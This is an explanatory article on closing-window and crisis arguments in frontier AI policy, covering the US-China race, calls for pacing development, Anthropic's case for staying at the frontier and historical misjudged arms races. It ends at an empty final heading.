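# Urgency and crisis framing in arguments about frontier AI development

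## What is a closing-window argument?

A closing-window claim is the claim that an option will soon disappear for good unless someone acts before a deadline or threshold. Conservationists make such claims about endangered species, and diplomats make them about peace talks. A closing-window argument adds the conclusion that, because little time remains, decision-makers should speed up or skip their normal procedures. These arguments often come with emergency framing, which presents a situation as a crisis so that unusual measures or shortened procedures seem justified.

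People on opposing sides of the AI debate argue this way. Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible because they think delay does more harm than speed. Others want a pause (a halt to AI development beyond a given level) and say the chance to call one is running out. The AI industry and its critics no longer divide into these two camps. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed pacing, which means slowing AI's improvement without halting it, as Ben Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The same day, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that swarms of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

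### The technology and who leads it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also counts systems that only match the best human performance across important fields. The choice of definition affects any deadline, since AI will meet a less demanding definition sooner.

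Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. By then, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still chose most of the goals.

American companies lead in frontier AI. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and a Google model next in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order at the top depends on the test. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and biology.

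Chinese models are close behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leaders with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only released models, and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

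Four closing windows often come up in arguments about frontier AI. Some people say democracies must build very powerful AI before their rivals do, or face a military and economic advantage they could never overcome. Some developers say careful companies must stay ahead, or less careful ones will decide how the technology turns out. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July fear that automated research could outpace human control before the world has the tools to slow it. Accelerationists point to the people who will die of diseases that AI would have helped cure if it had been built sooner.

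### Urgency and importance

How much time remains to act is a separate question from how much is at stake. A householder with a burst pipe has minutes to act, but the worst result is a ruined floor. Where to bury nuclear waste matters for thousands of years, yet a government can spend a decade deciding and make a better choice as a result.

The World Internet Conference sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. A risk is more urgent the more harm it is already causing, the faster that harm spreads and the less time is left to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The judgments are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds.

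Each of the four resulting combinations has its own response. When harm spreads fast but each incident is fairly small, as with much online fraud, the priority is to contain it quickly. Effects on jobs and schooling may be vast but build up gradually, so there is time to monitor them and adjust. Minor problems that people can easily correct need only routine management. For dangers that are both urgent and hard to reverse, the combination that sounds most like an emergency, the report recommends more checking. It calls for testing before release, safeguards set up in advance and, if necessary, postponement.

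A problem can also be urgent without a closing window. Fraud is urgent because it hurts people every day, but a government that fails to act this year can still act next year, though a great deal of harm will have happened in the meantime. Someone making a closing-window argument has to claim that delay would also take away the option to act.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

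1. After some date or threshold, an option disappears.
2. The loss would be grave, and nobody could undo it.
3. A particular action, taken now, would keep the option open.
4. Ordinary deliberation cannot finish in time.
5. So decision-makers should shorten the normal checks, or hand the decision to people who can act fast.

A speech or open letter may state only one or two of these claims and leave the audience to supply the rest. Assessing each claim separately is useful because any one of them can be false while the others are true.

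Without a deadline, waiting does not destroy the option to act, even if the stakes are enormous, the proposed action is sound and the legislature is slow. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, suspects that much talk of superintelligence involves no real deadline. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that researchers have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. O'Sullivan argues that a date that far off is near enough to justify huge investment and far enough away to put off accountability.

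His pattern fits Amodei's September warning poorly, since listeners can wait six months and see what happens. Even so, the warning is hard to refute, because Amodei spoke of what could happen "as soon as" six months later. If it has not happened by March 2027, that would still be consistent with his warning.

A threshold without a date raises a different difficulty, because someone has to be able to tell when it is near. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently escape human control. They write that such scenarios imply a "closing window of action". But almost none of the papers discussed the conditions the predicted future depends on, such as chips, investment and institutions, and the literature was unclear about which signs to look for. This is a serious gap,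 but it does not show that no threshold exists. They also searched for papers in September 2024, before AI companies published much of their current evidence about automated research.

Missing a real deadline may cause only a temporary loss. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days after a closed model had first reached its score, and the gap for China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days. A developer that falls behind can evidently reach the leader's old level within months, though the leader has moved on in the meantime. But anyone who argues that a lost lead can't be regained has to name something lasting that the leader would do with those months.

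The proposed action may also be the wrong one. A single company could stop its own work immediately, and someone convinced that time is short might demand that it do so. Anthropic objects that a lone pause would change which company is in front without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. It argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its objection is the right kind because the company accepts that the option is worth keeping and denies that a lone pause would keep it.

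### Treebeard and the pace of law

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June 2026, centres on the premise that deliberation is too slow. It opens with a scene from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise and ponderous tree-like being, to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Treebeard needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and the hobbits cannot hurry him. Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard.

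Amodei argues that AI is improving faster than Congress can legislate. By June 2026, AI models wrote most of the code at the biggest AI developers, though four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line. Congress can take several years to act. So far, AI has become more capable in a fairly predictable way as developers have used more computing power. If that continues for another year or two, Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress could then pass a law drafted for today's systems after much more powerful ones already exist.

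Amodei sees some value in slow government, because governments have grave powers that it is usually best not to use hastily. He also defends his company's earlier preference for rules that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. He attributes the change in position to new evidence, above all the ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in software.

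Amodei now wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would have the power to block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He describes the present as "a unique window of opportunity" because politicians have become unusually willing to act. This political window is separate from the technical one and could close even if AI progress stalled.

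Whether deliberation can finish in time depends on how long a particular decision takes and how long the particular option will last, so comparing the speed of AI with the speed of Congress does not settle it. The essay mentions AI transparency laws that California, New York and Illinois passed in 2025 and early 2026, which are some evidence that legislatures can respond. But they are weak evidence that Amodei's proposal could pass as quickly, because a power to keep products off the market is a much larger demand than disclosure.

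Deliberation can also begin before the deadline, which may remove the need to cut it short. Amodei gives the example of new drugs, which typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process. He suggests that drug agencies work out now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some existing tests. If the simulations later prove reliable, the agencies can adopt them at once because they will have debated the standards years earlier.

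Tolkien's Treebeard and his people finish deliberating after three days, then march on the enemy's stronghold and take it.

Some of Amodei's critics see more urgency than he does. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, replied that restricting the release of powerful AI would not be enough and that countries would have to restrict its development globally. If Amadori is right, Congress could require every safety test Amodei proposes, well before any deadline, and still lose the option it was trying to keep.

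Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs its own argument, because a hurried decision can also do lasting damage. The conclusion could mean either deciding faster or handing the decision to someone else. A parliament can vote in a month instead of a year and still make the decision itself, but if it leaves the matter to a minister or a company, it may find the power hard to take back. Amodei asks for faster legislation and worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. O'Sullivan thinks the race gives companies that control anyway. Each developer justifies its speed by pointing to a less careful competitor, and this reasoning leaves no room for a real pause or for democratic deliberation.

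Delay can also be a tactic. British American Tobacco ran a campaign to deny the urgency of tobacco's health risks and delay action on them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares this campaign with current demands for more evidence about AI. Officials who wait for "enough" evidence may no longer be able to do what is needed. The paper proposes starting with rules about process, which would help governments identify, study and debate the risks before they make larger decisions.

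## Why do some say AI must be built fast to beat rivals?

Some people argue that the first country to build superintelligence, or something close to it, will gain power that no other country can take away. They say a democracy that slows down would leave that power to an authoritarian state. Americans who argue this way usually have China in mind, and the window they describe is the time in which the United States can still build it first.

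### The case for speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in 2024 with an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wrote that dictators could use it to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. Aschenbrenner thought China could become competitive once its leaders took the technology seriously, especially if American laboratories kept guarding their secrets poorly. He also wanted a long lead for safety, because countries in a close race would abandon precautions for fear of losing.

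Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think a lead of a few months could matter. Suppose one country stays exactly three months behind another. If AI's capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month, the same lag makes them eight times as capable. (The ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.) "Eight times as capable" has no exact meaning, because nobody has a scale for it, but a follower could clearly stay only three months behind and still face a much stronger opponent. The lag might also grow if the leader's AI did better research than the follower's.

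US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to hold a similar view. In April 2026 he put the American lead at only three to six months, yet said that after a leap like Anthropic's Mythos model "it's very difficult to catch up", according to Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. At the same event he said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*.

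Even a short lead in AI could matter in computer security. Models such as Mythos find software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in June that even six days would matter, because America could spend them fixing flaws if it had such a model first, and China could spend them attacking if it did. Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026) recounts that Mast was speaking alongside a Republican senator who called the contest a "moral race".

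Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks the industry to slow down but accepts much of the reasoning for building AI fast. He says that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies are working to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He would therefore let American companies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects.

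President Donald Trump argued against a slowdown in September, saying it would let China catch up and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Benedict Collins reported in the TechRadar article *Pacing the Frontier*. People who fear losing control of AI can also conclude that America can't slow down. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a line of reasoning he often hears: America must slow down before AI escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't.

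### A lead in what, and how large?

Earlier races, such as the one to put a man on the Moon, had a clear finish line. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out that AI has none, because no two companies define "smarter than people" the same way. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, lists a dozen things a country could lead in, including cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in ordinary institutions. One country could have the best model at mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to name the specific gap and say what it would let China do.

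Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka's December 2026 figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is at the low end. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months, using both an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI and data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber tasks. The cyber lag is the most relevant to Mast's argument, and it gives American defenders far more than six days.

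These figures show that Chinese developers can reproduce and release for free roughly what the best American products could do a few months earlier. They are a poor measure of national strength. American companies have held back some of their best work. Anthropic, for example, at first released Mythos only to a small group of chosen organisations. Chinese companies may also have stronger models than the ones they publish. The tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the period in which it was made.

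Matching an advance is also easier than making it first. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute whom Thompson interviewed, says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on the hard problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and security. A company that can match a rival's model three months later might need much longer if the rival hadn't shown the advance was possible.

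The United States and China differ more in computing power than in published models. Bessent said in April that America's share of the world's computing power was above 50% and might reach 70% or 80% within a few years, citing studies he did not name. Bauschard says the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although counts vary with the definition. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". Bessent has a policy to defend, but if he is even roughly right, the United States has more time to spare than the model comparisons suggest. Computing power would matter even more if AI did the research, because the AI would need chips to run on.

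So far the leaders have not pulled away. The lags Raschka measured have not steadily widened since 2024, and Mozilla finds that the gap resets with each round of releases. This is some evidence against Bessent's claim that rivals will soon be unable to catch up, but it does not refute it, because the same lag in days can mean a larger difference in capability once progress speeds up.

The measured lead is also a problem for Amodei, who hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels. If American companies may slow down only by the length of their lead, and that lead is three to seven months, gaining most of that time would require China to slow down too or the United States to lengthen its lead, for example by restricting chip exports.

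### From a lead to dominance

The argument depends on a better model leading to lasting power. National security writers often speak of a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The essay treats the claim that a technology could give such an advantage as a premise that needs its own defence, which people who favour racing often leave out.

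Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that he doubts it. He accepts that America and China each have a reason to keep going because they fear each other. But he said nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that superintelligence would let one country disable another's nuclear forces. A country with armed submarines at sea can retaliate even after losing its networks on land, so an attacker would have to be confident of stopping nearly all the submarines at once.

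Bauschard notes that fielding drones also requires finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and moving the finished aircraft to the battlefield. China's strength in manufacturing might let it build a larger fleet with a slightly worse AI model. Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that superintelligence would speed up engineering and factory-building too. It might, but building factories takes time, and a rival a few months behind could be doing the same.

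*Winning arms races* asks what the winner would do next. If America builds human-level AI a year before China, other countries will know that it can be done, and they can copy or steal much of the method. Unless America uses that year to stop them, by force or by agreement, they will build it too. Advocates of racing seldom say which they intend, and force would be a far more drastic policy than building quickly.

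Some people now openly discuss using force. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former Obama administration official that raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres. China could reason the same way. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two co-authors argued in 2025 that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. The larger the American lead, the more Beijing might feel that it was running out of time to act. A later section covers whether racing creates the danger that racers cite, which is a question for both game models and diplomacy.

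The case for a modest lead is much stronger than the case for dominance. Having a few months to repair software before attackers get equally good tools is clearly useful, even if AI would never let anyone rule the world. That is a reason to stay ahead in cyberdefence, but it gives little support to the idea that second place in general AI would be "game over".

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

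Several Chinese companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across most fields. Chorzempa says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, both name it as a goal, though he considers himself an outlier in how seriously he takes such ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also described it as a goal to investors at a closed meeting in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June, Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

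jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but have not yet embraced the idea that superintelligence will soon follow. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose work Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine a gradual route in which AI learns from robots and the physical world. People in Silicon Valley more often imagine software rapidly improving itself in a loop. Qian suspects that each country's vision reflects its existing resources, since China has a strong robotics industry but too few chips.

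The Chinese state has its own priorities, including using AI in industry and keeping order at home. Sheehan says President Xi Jinping expects AI to help a huge number of industries, and the main policy of recent years, "AI+", puts it into manufacturing and scientific research. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in September, beginning with threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing fears people using AI to tear society apart well before it fears AI that acts on its own.

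In November, however, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took it as the journal's own view and saw no change of policy, and the article did not call for slowing down. Still, its warning makes it harder to claim that Chinese officials have never heard of the danger or would find it absurd.

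Some people in China also argue for racing. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, Zhou (2026) reports that a Chinese academic called the contest with America a "knockout game" that China cannot afford to lose, and warned that falling behind could weaken China's position over Taiwan. This argument is mostly the same as Bessent's, with the countries reversed.

When American executives called for a slowdown in September, Beijing dismissed the talk as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to Collins, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that malicious competition would disrupt efforts to govern AI. Beijing has some reason to be suspicious. Amodei's plan would have American companies slow down only as much as they could without losing first place, and he argues for it partly by describing a Chinese lead as a grave danger. A Chinese official might well see the plan as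 a way to keep America ahead while its companies move more slowly.

The two governments have nevertheless kept talking. In May, after meeting Xi in Beijing, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Bessent described a more specific aim, a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In September the governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs.

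The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". Bessent said both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

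Bessent believes China is willing to talk only because America is ahead. He may be right, which would make the lead useful for bargaining. A simpler possible explanation is that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear powerful AI in the wrong hands. Neither country has agreed to slow its own development, and Trump has ruled out a slowdown, so the common claim that China would refuse to join one remains untested.

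### Race talk and regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, examines how politicians and companies use the AI race to argue against regulation. He coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. If two rival countries both act on this belief, he argues, they end up exposed to dangerous AI and neither gains a lasting advantage.

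In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google also told the government that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but it never became law.

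Abiri then disputes three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice. The first is that speed produces a durable lead. He cites a Stanford University report in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules hold back innovation. Abiri thinks clear rules often help, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. He says environmental standards in the car industry, for example, helped Tesla and China's BYD emerge. The third is that speed makes a country safer. He replies that unregulated AI would give adversaries tools for cyberattacks and propaganda, then help small groups make biological weapons, and finally leave governments with systems they could not control.

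Events in 2026 partly support his view. In May Trump postponed an executive order on AI because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to the article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order asking companies to share advanced models with the government before release. Talk of a race with China had delayed regulation but not stopped it, although compliance with the order was voluntary.

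Even so, an argument can be true even if a company profits from it, and Abiri grants that AI raises real national security problems. His evidence on catching up concerns benchmark scores, which can't show how much a few months would matter if AI began improving itself. His evidence on innovation comes mostly from environmental rules, which industries had years to adapt to. A rule that delayed a new model by six months could eliminate the entire lead that Epoch AI measured in cyber tasks.

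The need to beat rivals may be a reason to oppose a long slowdown by one country alone, but someone who accepts that argument can still support a good deal of regulation that causes little delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety regulation would affect the race too little to matter, and could even help. Publishing test results or letting inspectors into a laboratory does little to reduce the lead of a country with most of the world's computing power. Amodei firmly believes in the race, and he still asks governments to make companies admit outside evaluators.

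### Misjudged rivals

Governments have raced against feared rivals before, and records that became available later show how accurate their estimates were. The American atomic bomb project began with a fear of Germany. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists directing the American effort, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead and wrote that a three-month delay could be fatal.

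The German army decided early in 1942 that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work shrank to a small reactor project. An Allied intelligence mission called Alsos learned this in November 1944 from German scientists' papers it found in Strasbourg. The reactor it captured the next spring had never sustained a chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued anyway. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left after he learned that Germany had given up. The United States used its bombs against Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

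Conant's fear was reasonable in 1942, given the quality of German physics and how little outsiders knew about German work. By the end of 1944 the original reason for haste was gone, but the project had gained other purposes and enormous momentum.

The missile gap of the late 1950s rested on weaker reasoning. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and American analysts estimated how many its factories could produce. In early 1960 they expected it to have 140 to 200 missiles ready to launch by mid-1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

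Satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true figure was probably about four. The United States was well ahead. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no missile gap, but the administration still expanded its missile programmes and eventually built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American advantage.

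Sputnik was different because the Soviet achievement was real. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, which proved that it had a powerful rocket. Many Americans concluded that it had hundreds of them, which the launch did not prove. The United States launched its own satellite 119 days later, a lag not much longer than the one Raschka measured for Kimi. In 1958 it also created the space agency NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA, and began paying for far more science education. These quick decisions had lasting benefits, and Congress made the main ones through ordinary legislation. The Soviet Union also sent the first human into space, in 1961, but its early lead did not stop the Americans from reaching the Moon first in 1969.

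Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The American monopoly had lasted four years, longer than any AI lead now on record, and had not given the United States lasting control over its rival. Someone who expects superintelligence to give the leading country that control has to explain what it would do differently from the United States.

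Outsiders can judge some of China's progress far better than Conant could judge Germany's, because anyone can download Kimi and test it. They know much less about unpublished models, military projects and what Chinese leaders intend. The worst errors about Germany and the Soviet Union concerned similar secrets, and analysts needed captured papers and satellite photographs to correct them.

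## Why do some say careful developers must stay in front?

Some developers argue that a company that takes AI's dangers seriously must stay at or near the front of the field, because if it falls behind it will lose its influence over how everyone else builds the technology. On this view, careful people have only a limited time to shape AI, and a careful company that slows down alone wastes that time. Anthropic is the best-known company that reasons this way.

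### The reasoning, step by step

The argument starts from the claim that somebody will build powerful AI no matter what any single company does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Another premise of this argument is that the danger of AI depends on how developers build it. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer added. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

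The third step is that only people working with the most capable models can study their dangers properly and set standards for the industry. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile, describes the company's view that safety research requires building and studying powerful systems. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* lays out a version with a commercial side, in which a company at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers, and careful people should be there because less careful companies will otherwise decide what the frontier looks like.

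Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the second step more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even the best practice Anthropic has in mind is "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, a careful developer is only slightly better than a careless one.

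The third step is weaker than it used to be. By Raschka's count, anyone can now download a model about as good as the best model the leading companies had three months earlier, so researchers can do a lot of safety work without owning a frontier laboratory. New dangers will still tend to appear first in unreleased models, but outside evaluators could study those models too if companies gave them access, as Anthropic has begun to do.

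OpenAI's founders once reasoned the same way about Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any effect on how AGI changed society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a careful project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and help it.

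Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei.

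### Being first and being copied

People often confuse two reasons for a careful company to lead. One is to build safe AI before anyone else builds unsafe AI. The other, which Anthropic calls the "race to the top", is to compete on safety so that rivals copy the careful company's practices.

"Safe AI first" requires someone to make use of the careful company's lead. If the careful company finishes in March and a careless one finishes in June, the careless company's system is just as dangerous as it would have been otherwise, unless someone uses those three months to prepare defences or stop the second project. The race to the top has no such end point. It works, if at all, by gradually spreading good habits, and it fails if rivals ignore the example or copy only the easy parts.

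Amodei says that Anthropic's strategy is not a race to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one. But in the same essay he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He seems to accept the "safe AI first" argument between countries but not between companies.

He also concedes "a real tension". A leading company can do more to get others to improve, but being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

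That footnote matters because, if a company in second place can also set an example, the case for being first depends on how much influence first place adds and how much acceleration it causes. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice, and that this is a poor trade when a company could run the safety race from second place. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but he doesn't estimate the added influence or the acceleration.

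### Do rivals copy safety practices?

Amodei says Anthropic influences other AI companies largely through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. When candidates accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure, and rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

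This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the only account of it comes from the man doing the recruiting. Mowshowitz likes the practice but thinks it could mislead Anthropic's rivals. Candidates who want to look like a good fit for Anthropic may praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much researchers care about those things.

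Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of possible copying. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models crossed set capability thresholds. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and say the frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

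But companies were also under other pressure to adopt such frameworks. The evaluator METR helped develop the idea and promoted it. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic probably made it easier for others by acting first, but several of the 11 would have needed a framework anyway.

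Anthropic's example seems to have drawn a matching promise from OpenAI very quickly in autumn 2026, and a weaker programme two months later. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company employee-like access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would begin with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Other safety researchers said it falls far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called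 for similar steps across the industry.

Results across the industry are uneven. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and ranked OpenAI first at assessing risk, as one would hope if companies were competing on safety. But Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The index noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

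### Who counts as careful?

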